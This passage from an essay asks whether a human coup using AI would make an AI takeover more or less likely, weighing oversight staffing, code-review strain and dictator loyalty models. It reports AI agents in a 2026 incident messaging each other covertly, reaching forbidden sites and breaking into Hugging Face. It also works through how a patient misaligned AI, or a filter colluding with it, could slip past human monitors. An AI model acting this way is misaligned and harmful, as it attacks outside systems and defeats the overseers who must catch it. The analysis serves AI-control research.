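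Competition explains much of the haste in AI development, and a successful coup removes some of that competition. In the discussion of Forethought's report, another participant argued that racing causes most of the risk of an AI takeover, so a human takeover might even prevent an AI takeover by ending the race. Finnveden agreed in part. He thought the remaining risk would be much lower after a successful coup, partly because the race within that country would be over.

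A slower pace could make up for a shortage of people. Ten specialists with a year to study each new model may learn as much about it as a far larger team with a month. A ruling group with no domestic competitors, shareholders or elections could decline to build a stronger model until its people had understood the last one. It could also keep copies of its models and examine them again later. Davidson suggested on AXRP that AI companies should deposit copies in a secure place so that others could test them with better methods years later, though his aim was to deter company heads from planting secret loyalties.

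Davidson replied to Finnveden that the international race would continue, and that he would still expect reckless competition. Finnveden answered that AI must already be very capable before anyone can use it to seize a country. If that country is also far ahead of the others, its new ruler could probably soon end the international race too, and would likely be willing to try, having just staged a coup at home. Finnveden accepted that this argument doesn't work if the race is close.

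Much therefore depends on the size of the lead. But even with a big lead, the ruler has to want to slow down, and Davidson expects a dictator who has taken power with AI to be more aggressive abroad than an elected government. Such a dictator might want to dominate the world, or force other countries to pay extortionate prices for AI they can't get elsewhere. Filan added that anyone who stages a coup is probably "a bit of a bellicose person". Ending the international race by force would also mean quickly giving AI a great deal of military work instead of pausing.

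The ruler can put off training the next model, but he has just driven out many of the people who used to run the state and needs AI to replace them immediately. Most of his models at that point will be products of the race. Davidson thinks that the possibility of a human takeover makes the race worse beforehand, because the winner stands to gain much more and the losers could end up completely dominated. Slowing down would therefore help a ruling group more with future models than with those already in use.

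Davidson also doubted Finnveden's view that a successful coup is a good sign about the AI. He gave more weight to the concern that a society careless enough to allow a coup had probably neglected alignment too.

### Ten people, and the shortage in free societies

Whether a coup makes loss of control more likely depends on how well AI would be supervised without one. The outside teams from METR and Apollo Research that work inside Anthropic and OpenAI have only six members each. If free societies are also badly short of careful, independent people who can check AI, a coup may weaken supervision less than it first appears.

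*Ten people on the inside* (January 2025) describes how bad things could be without a coup. Its author, Buck Shlegeris, works at Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI safely even if it is misaligned. He suggests that a developer that took the risk seriously might aim for a chance below 1% that its AI escapes in the first year of use, but he thinks competition will probably keep developers from holding themselves to this. He imagines a company that pays lip service to the danger while only ten of its people are really concerned about it. They have little influence, so they can only do things that the company finds easier to tolerate than to stop, and they might get 3% of its computing power. He finds this scenario "scarily plausible", whether the company is the clear leader or one of several careless competitors.

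Shlegeris nevertheless thinks these ten people could substantially reduce the risk if they were really thoughtful about it, and that "ten is much better than zero". This is the most direct support for the idea that a few trusted people might be enough, although he claims only that they would help.

Ten people working for a ruling group might even have some advantages over his ten. Their work would protect the ruler's survival, so the ruler could give them far more than 3% of the computing power and order everyone else to cooperate. A comment on the essay also suggests that the first few people matter most. The commenter, who talks to people thinking of leaving AI companies, usually advises them to stay if the company has very few safety staff, but thinks one more person makes much less difference at Anthropic, which already has many.

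Other commenters on *Ten people on the inside* thought Shlegeris was too optimistic. One guessed that ten people in a company of a thousand researchers would get about 0.3% of the computing power rather than 1%, because the company would find other people's work more useful, though he thought they could still do something with that. His main objection was that almost nothing useful can be done without making somebody else's work harder, so the ten would have little room to act. He also thought that a well-chosen group of ten might achieve something, but that ten safety researchers picked at random probably wouldn't. Another commenter granted that at least some of the ten would need unusual drive and political skill.

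A ruler's backing would address the complaint about getting in other people's way, but it wouldn't ensure that he had the right ten people. He would choose them for loyalty as well as ability, and he might see the political skill that helps a safety researcher get things done in a company as a sign that they could conspire against him.

One commenter listed ways in which even modest efforts could fail. The company might stop information from passing between its departments, or avoid hiring people who worry about misalignment because it decides they cause constant trouble. Or it might use AI to do so much of the work that a tiny core of people could run a secret project with hardly anyone else knowing. That core would already be close to a ruling group, and a company could get there lawfully. This weakens the case against small groups, because some free countries could have nearly as little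 checking of AI as a dictatorship.

How much a coup would matter depends on how well the free society was preventing misalignment beforehand. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) ranks five situations by how much effort goes into preventing misalignment. He estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% in the best and 75% in the worst, where hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort. A small internal team with limited computing power, much like Shlegeris's ten, comes just above the worst. These are one person's estimates, but if they are roughly right, a coup could greatly increase the risk in a country that was doing well. It could do much less damage in a country already near the bottom, where a ruler frightened of his own AI might conceivably improve matters.

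Shlegeris's ten people also have outside help that a ruling group's ten would probably lack. He expects many more people outside the company than inside it to care about the danger, and he wants the outsiders to make the insiders more effective by doing research that the company can use. A ruling group could use research that foreigners published, if it was willing to rely on it, but it couldn't easily tell foreigners what was going wrong with its own systems.

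People inside a company in a free country can also leave and talk. One commenter on Shlegeris's essay counted around six people who had called OpenAI's attitude to risk reckless when they announced they were leaving. Others disputed how many had left for that reason, and some thought they would have done more good by staying. But everyone in the argument could name these people and quote them.

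## How many people the checking would take, and how many would be left

Finnveden did not estimate how many people it would take to supervise an AI workforce, and Shlegeris's figure of ten is a guess about what a careless company would tolerate. No state runs on AI agents yet, so nobody can count how many people it would need to check their work. The closest evidence comes from software companies, where AI already does much of the work and people are still responsible for it.

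### Code review when AI writes the code

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its own codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). The figure counts only production code that the company can trace to Claude. It is probably too low, because the tracing has gaps and other automatic tools produced some of the remaining lines. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code.

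The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and ignores its quality. But a reviewer's workload grows with the quantity. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, and the engineer who oversaw the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years. If checking a fix takes even a tenth as long as writing it, one person would need about five months to check them all carefully.

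Anthropic reports that human code review has become "a new bottleneck". An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it goes into the codebase. When the company ran this reviewer over past changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Human engineers had missed all of those bugs, so the tool helps, but about two thirds would have got past both.

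*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured the same strain at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told several hundred engineers to use AI to double their output, counted in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. The company gave the researchers records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026, and logs of when each developer used AI tools. Because developers took up the tools at different times, the researchers could compare the change in each one's monthly output with the change among colleagues whose use of AI had stayed the same.

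The company reached its target in the tenth month. The researchers' more cautious estimate is that a developer's own use of AI raised output about one and a half times by April 2026. Nobody assigned the tools at random, so the exact size of that effect is uncertain. The review figures are simpler because they only describe what happened. Compared with early 2025, the company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to about 84%.

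Human reviewers also commented on a smaller share of pull requests, about 21%, down from about 39%. The typical reviewer commented on about three a month throughout the study, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Some of those silent approvals may have followed a careful reading, but as their workload doubled, reviewers seem to have given the same amount of visible attention and let the rest through. Because the total number of pull requests also grew, the number without a written comment from a human reviewer roughly quadrupled.

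There is no sign that the quality of the code collapsed. Developers merged nearly the same share of proposals as before, and the share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly. This is some evidence that much of the old review was unnecessary, which would help a ruling group with few reviewers. He and colleagues read these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but point out that their measures miss outages, hidden defects and code that becomes hard to maintain.

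The reassurance also applies only to ordinary mistakes. When a program crashes, a user complains and somebody undoes the change. An AI that hides its aims would try to produce changes that work, so nobody would have a reason to undo them.

Proposals that the company labelled as AI-made took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than other proposals by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. Late in the study, the company began to let some changes through on an AI's approval, and He and colleagues conclude that the company kept pace by having work bypass human reviewers.

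This was one company, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, and the strain might be smaller where AI produces less. But the company could ask almost any of its engineers to review code, and its pool of reviewers grew by half. A ruling group would lack that advantage, because after a coup it would have more work to check and fewer people to check it.

### The work of investigating one incident

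Understanding a serious incident takes far more effort than routine review of individual changes, as the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 showed.

People at OpenAI saw warning signs well beforehand. According to the company's technical report, an OpenAI team noticed in late May that agents were leaving messages for one another and reaching internet sites that were off limits. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced the activity to a test of hacking skill and found that agents were passing messages, but advised that the test didn't need to stop. After another alert on July 5, they took a compromised system offline. The leaders responsible for incidents still didn't realise how much the agents were communicating, and testing resumed on July 7.

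The agents got into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13, and Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken in. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents only on July 20, after a new alert the day before. Part of the evidence came from Hugging Face, whose investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI had monitoring software and a security team on call, but it still took a week after the attack ended to find out that its agents were responsible. A government department that had suffered the same attack might be slower to tell a ruler that his AI was responsible.

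OpenAI then brought in teams from across the company and hired outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike. It reviewed millions of earlier runs of its models to find the origins of the behaviour. Hugging Face had a similar problem with much less evidence. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face as finding that "reconstructing 17,600 actions by hand was impractical".

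OpenAI also let in three outside investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research. They spent six days at the company over three visits between July 29 and August 16, and published their findings on August 26. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the material they had to read included more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and written reasoning, and many were several million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) long.

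Suppose each transcript had only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to get through one. Three people reading six hours a day would need about ten years to read all 1,300 transcripts, even without taking notes or rereading anything.

So they gave most of the reading to AI. OpenAI let them use its GPT-5.6 Sol model for free, and they used roughly $400,000 worth in six days. Over the three visits, the company raised their rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Large teams of copies of the model searched the transcripts and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis.

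The three investigators checked samples by hand, but the material was hard to follow out of context, so they had to defer substantially to the AI. They did catch some of its mistakes. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, which the investigators took some time to notice, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. The AI also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, which may have made their deceptions look milder. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the break-in, running about 5% of the agents involved. METR found no case in which it had lied in its analysis, but isn't confident it would have noticed one.

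Greenblatt, who did most of the work on the transcripts, wrote on X that he had half-jokingly called the investigation a "slop-vestigation". He mainly concluded that there are no good ways yet to understand or oversee what AI "swarms" do and want. He noted that the agents reading the transcripts were about as capable as the agents they were reading about.

This case still gives some support to relying on small teams. Three people with enough computing power reconstructed most of what 1,200 agents had done over several days, which METR thinks would have been completely infeasible in that time without AI. A ruling group's investigators would also have some advantages over outsiders. They could order the company to hand over everything on the first day, whereas the three outsiders had to request data and could not question the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had blocked access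 to it.

But more than three people did the work. OpenAI's staff assembled the data, and nine of its researchers answered questions at some length. For the first two visits the team had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out that this left gaps, and OpenAI gave them a much fuller set of 1,196. They expanded and revised their report substantially after each return visit. The final account would have been worse if nobody had been able and willing to tell the company that its data was incomplete.

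The investigation also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it belonged to a wider pattern. These are the questions that matter most to a ruler afraid of his own AI, and he would want both answered before he trusted the next model. Answering them would take people who understand training as well as people who can read logs.

### Who would stay, and who would obey

It is hard to say how many people could do this work, because the skills don't come with any one job. A security engineer who can trace an intrusion through a network may know nothing about a model's internals, and many people who train models have never looked for hidden goals. After a coup, some of the people who could do the work leave or refuse to do it, and the ruling group trusts only some of those who remain.

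The best-known case of AI staff defying the people in charge happened at OpenAI, whose board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it although he had voted for the dismissal as a board member. Altman returned within a week.

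This shows that AI experts don't simply obey whoever holds formal authority, and that they can act together very quickly. A general who took over an AI company might find that nearly everyone he needed was ready to quit. But the staff defied the board, which was supposed to oversee their boss, because they supported him. If the boss led the coup, the same loyalty could help him. Still, wanting a popular chief executive back is very different from helping him overthrow a government, and we can't tell from the 2023 letter how many would go that far.

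The employees also had good reason to think defiance was safe. Another company was offering them work, a planned share sale was at stake, and the law protected their right to quit. After a coup there might be no independent employer in the country, and signing such a letter might be a crime. Most people who hadn't left before the borders closed would then probably stay. The ruling group would have their labour, but it would be much less sure of their honesty.

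How many qualified people the group trusted would depend partly on where the group came from. The chief executive of an AI company would start in the best position, because he knows which of his engineers are good, has worked with some of them for years, and employs people who already understand the models that run his government. But the employees who know most about misbehaving AI may be among the most alarmed by what he is doing. He may also have laid off many engineers before the coup because AI could do their work.

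A head of state has police, courts and control of the borders, but few AI experts of his own. The public AI safety institutes employ some, but probably far fewer than he would need. He would have to rely on the staff of companies he has just taken over, who know much more about the systems than he does. He has no history with them to help him judge who is telling the truth. He could ask the companies' managers to vouch for their people, but then he would have to trust the managers.

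Officers who seize power would have thousands of people the army has already vetted, all used to following orders. They could guard data centres, read logs and be ready to shut the AI down, and some military specialists know a lot about hacking. But very few could examine a language model for hidden goals, and senior officers would have trouble telling a good AI engineer from one who only sounded confident.

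### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows how these factors combine. The numbers are assumptions chosen to be easy to follow, not estimates.

Suppose a state runs 30,000 AI agents around the clock. That is a small number for a whole state, since OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July hacking tests alone. Together, the 30,000 agents work 720,000 hours a day. If a person needs an hour to check an hour of an agent's work and can do this for six hours a day, checking everything would take 120,000 people.

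Before the coup, the country has 1,000 people able to check the agents' work. Together they check 6,000 hours of it a day, or one hour in every 120. Suppose that one day the agents spend 100 hours, scattered at random, on something seriously wrong. If *c* is the share of hours that people check, the chance that they check at least one of the bad hours is 1 − (1 − *c*)^100, which is about 57% when *c* is 1/120.

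After the coup, 40% of these people stay, and the ruling group trusts 10% of those who do. That leaves 40 people, who check 240 hours of AI work a day, or one hour in every 3,000. The chance that they look at a bad hour falls to about 3%. To check as much as the full staff did, each of the 40 would have to check 25 times as many hours as before, which leaves less than two and a half minutes for each hour of work.

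A thousand people checking at random would still miss every bad hour on more than four days in ten. It would take about 3,500 people to have a 95% chance of catching at least one in a day. So if the AI workforce is large, even a free country can't rely on random checks.

Everyone would therefore use AI to decide where to look. Suppose an AI filter marks the most suspicious 1% of the work, which is 7,200 hours a day, and this includes all 100 bad hours. The 40 trusted people can check one in 30 of the marked hours, which raises their chance of seeing at least one bad hour to about 97%. With this filter, 40 people are much more likely to find a bad hour than 1,000 people without it.

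The result depends almost entirely on the filter. If it marks half of the bad hours, the chance for the 40 falls to about 82%, and if it marks a tenth, to about 29%. If it marks none, because it makes the same mistakes as the agents it watches or is helping them, people who look only at marked work will find nothing, however many of them there are. Whether an AI filter can be reliable enough is a question about AI review, separate from staff numbers.

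The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise a bad hour whenever they look at one. If they recognise only one in ten, the 40 people with a perfect filter succeed on about 28% of days instead of 97%. The team of 40 is for a ruling group from a government, and the table adds two other team sizes. It assumes that a group from a company trusts a quarter of the people who stay, which gives a team of 100, and that a group from an army trusts 2%, which gives a team of eight. These shares are invented, like the other inputs.

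| Team | Random checks | Perfect AI filter | Perfect filter, but reviewers recognise one bad hour in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people, before the coup | 57% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 100 people, group from a company | 8% | nearly 100% | 57% |
| 40 people, group from a government | 3% | 97% | 28% |
| 8 people, group from an army | 0.7% | 49% | 6% |

*Chance of noticing at least one of 100 bad hours in a day.*

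If the filter and the reviewers are both very good, even eight reviewers have about a 50% chance of catching a problem on a single day, and 1,000 reviewers do little better than 40. The number of reviewers matters much more when they often miss problems in what they review.

There is reason to think reviewers would often miss a problem even when they looked at the right activity. On June 27 the staff on call at OpenAI did look at the right activity and understood what the agents were doing, but still judged that the test could continue. The three outside investigators found individual messages and snippets of reasoning hard to interpret without a lot of surrounding context, and a reviewer who sees one hour of one agent's work has very little. Reviewers would also have to tell deliberate faults from the many honest ones. Anthropic found that on the most open-ended tasks, Claude clearly succeeded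 without correction in 76% of its employees' coding sessions in May 2026, as judged by another copy of Claude. In the remaining quarter or so, something probably went wrong or needed correcting.

The calculation also treats each day separately, which understates what a small team could catch over time. If the agents do 100 bad hours every day for a month, the 40 people have about a 63% chance of checking at least one of them, even without a filter. So a small team would probably discover an AI that misbehaves all the time. But a patient AI might misbehave for only a single hour, on the day it mattered. The 40 people would have a one in 3,000 chance of checking that hour at random, and even 1,000 people would have only a one in 120 chance.

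When a reviewer notices something, somebody has to find out how far the problem goes, as the investigators at OpenAI did. If 20 of the 40 people spent a few weeks on such an investigation, the other 20 would have less than a 2% chance of catching the next 100 bad hours by random checks. A misaligned AI could use a minor scandal to keep the checkers busy.

The assumption that one hour of review is enough for each agent-hour may also be too optimistic. In *AI 2027* the copies of Agent-4 think at least 50 times as fast as people, so in an hour one copy would do as much as a person does in more than a working week. A reviewer with one hour to check that work could read a summary, probably written by an AI, and look closely at a few decisions.

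The small team could ignore most of the work. Mistakes by an agent that answers letters about parking fines matter much less than mistakes by one that trains the next model or controls weapons. The group could pick the 300 agents in the most sensitive positions, 1% of the total, and have its 40 people check one in every 30 hours of those agents' work. If the trouble starts among those 300, this has the same effect as the AI filter and doesn't require trusting any AI. But in July 2026 it started among agents taking a test, and few people would have put them on a list of sensitive positions.

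## Why insecure rulers choose loyal subordinates over able ones

The 40 trusted people in that calculation are of little use if they can't recognise a problem, so a ruler who fears his own AI has good reason to pick the best experts he can find. But insecure rulers often seem to prefer loyal generals and ministers to able ones. Economists and political scientists have built several models to explain why, though they disagree about how general the pattern is.

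### The vizier who can spot a winning plot

In *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, Gehlbach credits the economists Egorov and Sonin with the first model of the loyalty-competence trade-off. Their model, in *Dictators and their Viziers* (2011), has a ruler, a vizier (his chief minister) and plotters who want to overthrow the ruler, only some of whom are strong enough to succeed. The ruler decides how competent a vizier to hire and how to reward him. When a plotter appears, the vizier estimates the plotter's strength, then stays loyal or changes sides. Changing sides takes little effort, because he can betray the ruler by doing nothing to stop the plot.

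Competence here means a vizier's ability to tell strong plotters from weak ones. The ruler wants this skill, because a vizier without it would waste money and troops on enemies who pose no danger. But the same skill lets the vizier see when to change sides. An incompetent vizier will usually stay out of plots, because he can't tell which will succeed and joining the wrong one could get him killed. A competent vizier can wait for a plot that will work.

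Threats do little to stop him, because only a ruler who survives the plot can punish anyone. A simplified version of the argument, with invented numbers, shows how much this matters. Suppose the ruler pays the vizier *w* for staying loyal, and the plotter offers him a reward *R* if the plot succeeds. Joining a plot that fails costs him *L*, perhaps his property or his life. If *p* is the chance, as the vizier sees it, that the plotter is strong, he stays loyal as long as

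*w* + (1 − *p*) × *L* ≥ *p* × *R*

Suppose the ruler pays 2, the plotter offers 10, and a failed betrayal costs 10. Of every 100 plotters, 30 are strong. A mediocre vizier judges 70% of plotters correctly, so he recognises 21 of the strong ones and mistakes 21 of the weak ones for strong. When a plotter looks strong, the chance *p* that he really is strong is therefore only 50%. Loyalty is worth 7, which is the ruler's 2 plus the expected loss of 5 that the vizier avoids. Betrayal is worth 5, half the plotter's offer, so the vizier stays loyal every time.

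An able vizier who judges 90% of plotters correctly recognises 27 strong ones and mistakes only 7 weak ones for strong. When a plotter looks strong to him, *p* is about 79%. Betrayal is then worth 7.9 and loyalty about 4.1, so he changes sides, and 27 plots in every 100 bring the ruler down. To keep him, the ruler would have to pay about 5.9, nearly three times more than before. If the vizier never made mistakes, the ruler would have to match the plotter's whole offer of 10, and doubling the punishment wouldn't help because the vizier would only join plots that succeed.

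If a ruler is weaker, so that 50 of every 100 plotters are strong, even the mediocre vizier is right 70% of the time when he thinks a plotter will win, and he changes sides too. The ruler would have to settle for someone who judges at most 60% of plotters correctly, which is hardly better than tossing a coin. If only 10 in 100 plotters are strong, the able vizier is right just half the time when he thinks a plotter will win, so he stays loyal. The main result of Egorov and Sonin's paper is that weak and vulnerable rulers hire mediocre people, while a secure ruler can hire able ones.

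In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), Sonin calls his a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work but is poor for precise forecasts. He thinks it explains why Hitler replaced professional military leaders with old Nazi colleagues late in the war, and why Russia in 2013 had election officials without basic statistical skills. He adds that ministers can't be quite as incompetent as members of parliament, because they have more responsibility.

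His examples fit the model, but a ruler may also appoint cronies because he owes them favours or overrates them. Francois, Rainer and Trebbi (2014), in *The Dictator's Inner Circle*, offer more systematic evidence from cabinets in postcolonial sub-Saharan Africa. A minister's risk of dismissal rises at first and drops once he is entrenched. They argue that leaders' fears for their own survival explain much of the lack of competence in these governments, although they infer those fears from when ministers lost their jobs.

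### Subordinates who could work for the next ruler

An able subordinate can be a risk even if he is no good at judging plots. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov 2016) models a subordinate who chooses how loyally to protect the ruler and also does some other job, such as running the economy. Competence matters only for the other job. When a ruler falls, his successor may hire people who are out of work.

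Zakharov shows that less competent subordinates are more loyal, presumably because a good economist, unlike a bad one, can expect a job under the next ruler. Rulers who care about economic performance hire more competent people and therefore lose power sooner. Rulers who give more weight to the future hire incompetent people more often, so long reigns aren't associated with better economic results. On this account, an AI specialist would be among the least loyal people a ruler could hire, because any successor would need her, as would foreign governments and companies.

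A ruler could try to close off these alternatives by forbidding experts to leave. But Pantoja, Gehlbach and Luo (2025), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of Autocracy*, point out that when a dictator treats resignation as a betrayal, punishable by prison or death, a subordinate who wants to leave may have no option but to try to seize power.

### Why some rulers hire the best general they can find

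McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, argue that rulers don't have to choose between loyalty and competence. The dilemma is that an army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow him. In their model, the ruler knows how competent each general is and decides how many troops and weapons to give him. The general's strength is his competence multiplied by these resources, and it counts equally in a war and in a coup. A more competent general costs the ruler nothing extra, but troops and weapons cost money. So a ruler who wants a less dangerous army should give a competent general fewer resources, because an incompetent one would need more to provide the same strength.

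They also object to how Egorov and Sonin define competence. If an incompetent vizier makes the ruler more likely to lose to his enemies, saving on the vizier's pay is much less attractive.

A serious outside threat makes the general more loyal, because if he seizes power, he will have to face the same enemy. Suppose ruling the country is worth 1 to the general and his present position is worth *b*. Staging a coup costs him *c*. His strength is *S*, on a scale where the ruler's own guard has strength 1, and the outside threat has size *T*. He stays loyal if

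*T* ≥ (*S* / *c*) × [*S* / (*S* + 1) − (*b* + *c*)]

With the values from McMahon and Slantchev's illustrations, *b* = 0.25 and *c* = 0.30, a general of strength 3 has a 75% chance of taking power. He rebels if the threat has size 1. He stays loyal if it has size 2 or more, because after a coup he would have at most a 60% chance of surviving the enemy. If his position were worth 0.5 instead of 0.25, he would stay loyal whatever the threat. This gives a ruler a reason to choose generals from groups that already do well under him.

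When the ruler and the general both know how large the threat is, no coups happen in the model, and the ruler always picks the ablest general from a privileged group. When only the general knows, a ruler who thinks the threat is probably small gives the general few resources. The general stays loyal, but the country is badly prepared if the threat turns out to be large. A ruler who thinks the threat is probably large gives the general more resources, and the general uses them for a coup if the threat turns out to be small.

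McMahon and Slantchev test part of this on Saddam Hussein's Iraq. Early in the war with Iran, many officers whom Hussein had chosen from his own party and region did badly, and he replaced them. McMahon and Slantchev then followed the 27 senior commanders of 1987 and 1988 into the first years of peace. If Hussein had tolerated able generals only because of the war, he should have removed them afterwards, but 11 kept their posts and 8 were promoted. Two had died, two had retired, and the fate of four is unknown. The evidence covers one country and a small group, and McMahon and Slantchev call it only suggestive. Hussein also learned who could command from the battles his officers lost, and few rulers would choose to test competence that way.

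Paine (2022) argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that an army can also betray a ruler by refusing to defend him against an uprising. He thinks competent armies are dangerous mainly because they often survive a change of regime intact, which gives them little reason to save the ruler unless the rebels threaten everyone at the top, including the officers. He concludes that rulers prefer competence only when they face such a threat.

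In the newest model, by Gehlbach, Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, the threat comes from the subordinate himself instead of an outside plotter, and the ruler can choose to have no deputy. According to a summary in the American Economic Association's *Models of Autocracy* (2026), competent subordinates have a further reason to attempt a coup because they would be better at preventing coups once in power. An incompetent ruler who gains a lot from holding office is more likely to rule alone, as Gehlbach says Idi Amin did in Uganda, often serving as his own defence minister. Most rulers with a deputy choose someone who is neither too able nor too incompetent, and Gehlbach's example is Stalin's choice of Vyacheslav Molotov. Very able rulers can work with very able people, as Kemal Atatürk did with İsmet İnönü, but Gehlbach regards such partnerships as exceptions.

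### AI as a subordinate without ambition

These models describe people, and extending them to AI is speculative. AI seems at first to remove the trade-off between loyalty and ability. An AI system that works as intended doesn't want to be rich or to outlive the regime, so plotters have nothing to offer it. In the condition above, *R* is then zero, and the AI stays loyal however well it judges the plotters. The ruler could therefore use an AI of any ability without risking betrayal.

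If the AI is misaligned, *R* may be enormous, and the AI may judge its chances better than any vizier could. Like the vizier who never makes mistakes, it would change sides only when nobody could punish it any more. The ruler could not secure its loyalty with rewards, since he doesn't know what it wants. He has a fair idea of what a human vizier wants, and he protects himself by hiring a less clever one. If he chose a less capable AI, he would give up much of what he wanted it for.

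Gehlbach's version fits better than Egorov and Sonin's because the AI wouldn't need an outside plotter to approach it. But there could also be an outside plotter if the AI is secretly loyal to the head of the company that trained it.

McMahon and Slantchev advise hiring the able general and limiting his resources. A ruler could use his best AI to analyse data and draft plans, but keep it away from weapons, networks and the training of its successors. He wouldn't need to know whether it was loyal. But a ruling group that has replaced its soldiers and officials with AI has already given AI most of what a coup requires. The advice also assumes that the ruler knows what resources he has given, but in 2026 OpenAI's agents spent weeks using channels that nobody had meant to give them.

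He could also follow Stalin's example and put weaker AI, which his people can understand, in the most sensitive positions. The models of dictatorship suggest that this would come naturally to a ruler who is nervous about the AI. If he thinks of it as a tool, he will see no reason to accept a worse one, particularly if a foreign rival is using the best.

### Why the ruler fears the people who could check it

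A ruler needs people to check whether his AI is loyal, and the trade-off between loyalty and ability is worse with them than it was with ministers. Once AI does the work of soldiers and police, his power depends on the AI obeying him. An engineer who discovers that the security systems would ignore the ruler's orders in some situation has learned what a plotter needs to know. Egorov and Sonin's vizier is dangerous because he can tell when the ruler is weak, and anyone who can check the AI competently can tell this too. That person may also be able to change the AI so that it obeys them or their friends.

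Mediocrity also does more harm when the job is checking AI. A mediocre finance minister still collects some taxes, but an AI checker who can't find a hidden flaw is almost useless against a misaligned AI, even if employing him is safe for the ruler. By Sonin's reasoning about ministers, the responsibility of the job should lead the ruler to choose abler people, but only if he understands how much depends on them.

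A ruler may have less reason to choose loyalty over ability when the threat is a misaligned AI, because it threatens the engineers as much as the ruler. This is close to the case in which Paine thinks an able army stays loyal. Zakharov's able subordinate can hope for a job under the next human ruler, but probably not under an AI. If everyone at the top knew that the AI was dangerous, the experts would have little reason to plot, and the ruler could trust them with a great deal.

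However, the experts who check the AI will usually know how dangerous it is before the ruler does, and McMahon and Slantchev expect trouble in that situation. If the ruler thinks the AI is probably safe, he gives the checkers little access to it. They stay loyal, but they can't help him if he is wrong. If he thinks it is probably dangerous, he gives them access to its internals and perhaps the power to switch it off or retrain it. If the AI actually obeys whoever controls it, the checkers then control the most valuable thing in the country, and no shared enemy keeps them loyal.

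The ruler's experience will also incline him to fear people more than AI. As McMahon and Slantchev note, coups caused more than two thirds of the irregular changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002. No AI has yet overthrown a government. A man who has just staged a coup knows how people betray rulers, but he may never have caught an AI hiding anything from him.

A ruler who chooses the wrong experts may not find out. Saddam Hussein assumed that good party members made good officers, and lost battles against Iran corrected him within a couple of years. A ruling group could just as easily assume that its loyal engineers were good ones, but an AI that was waiting for its chance to act against the group would avoid visible failures that could reveal the mistake.

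### Secure rulers and rulers who know the technology

Egorov and Sonin's argument applies to insecure rulers, and AI might make a ruler very secure. If AI police find most conspiracies early and AI soldiers never mutiny, few human plots can succeed. Suppose only one plotter in 100 is strong enough to win. With the payoffs used earlier, even a vizier who judges 99% of plotters correctly stays loyal, because when he expects a plotter to win, he is right only half the time. Such a ruler could hire able people with little fear of betrayal.

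AI police could make a ruler feel secure enough to keep able experts, which is probably the best reason to doubt that a ruling group would drive them out. But his security depends on the AI's obedience, which those experts are supposed to check. The more he doubts the AI, the more he needs them and the less safe he feels hiring them. AI police also protect him less against the people who maintain them.

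The argument is also weaker for a ruler who understands the technology. McMahon and Slantchev find that the dilemma shrinks as the ruler's own estimate of the threat approaches the general's, and Gehlbach and his co-authors find that competent rulers are more willing to recruit competent people. A chief executive who trained as an engineer, and can tell a serious finding from an excuse, could therefore keep better experts than a general or a president could. When two of them disagreed, he could judge who was right. But he could still read only a tiny part of the evidence, and he would be relying on what he had learned about earlier systems.

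The models also mostly pair one ruler with one subordinate who chooses whatever benefits him most. In reality, some engineers would serve a regime they believed in for little reward, and others would sabotage it at great risk to themselves. A ruler might also fear a hundred specialists less than one vizier, since no specialist knows the whole system and each can report on the others, so he could keep more able people. But if he kept them apart to limit what each one knew, nobody could notice problems that show up only when specialists compare notes.

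## What happened when rulers purged their experts or kept them under guard

Egorov and Sonin's model of the ruler and his vizier explains why nervous rulers might get rid of able people, but it doesn't show how much they lose by it. A few governments have dismissed a large share of their experts within a year or two, mostly for political reasons, and economists and historians have tried to measure the effects. Other governments kept experts they distrusted under watch, sometimes very successfully. None of these experts was checking AI, so why each policy worked or failed matters more than how often.

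### German scientists after 1933

In April 1933 Hitler's government passed a law that let it expel Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included the universities. Göttingen, then one of the best places in the world for mathematics and physics, soon lost Max Born, Richard Courant and Emmy Noether.

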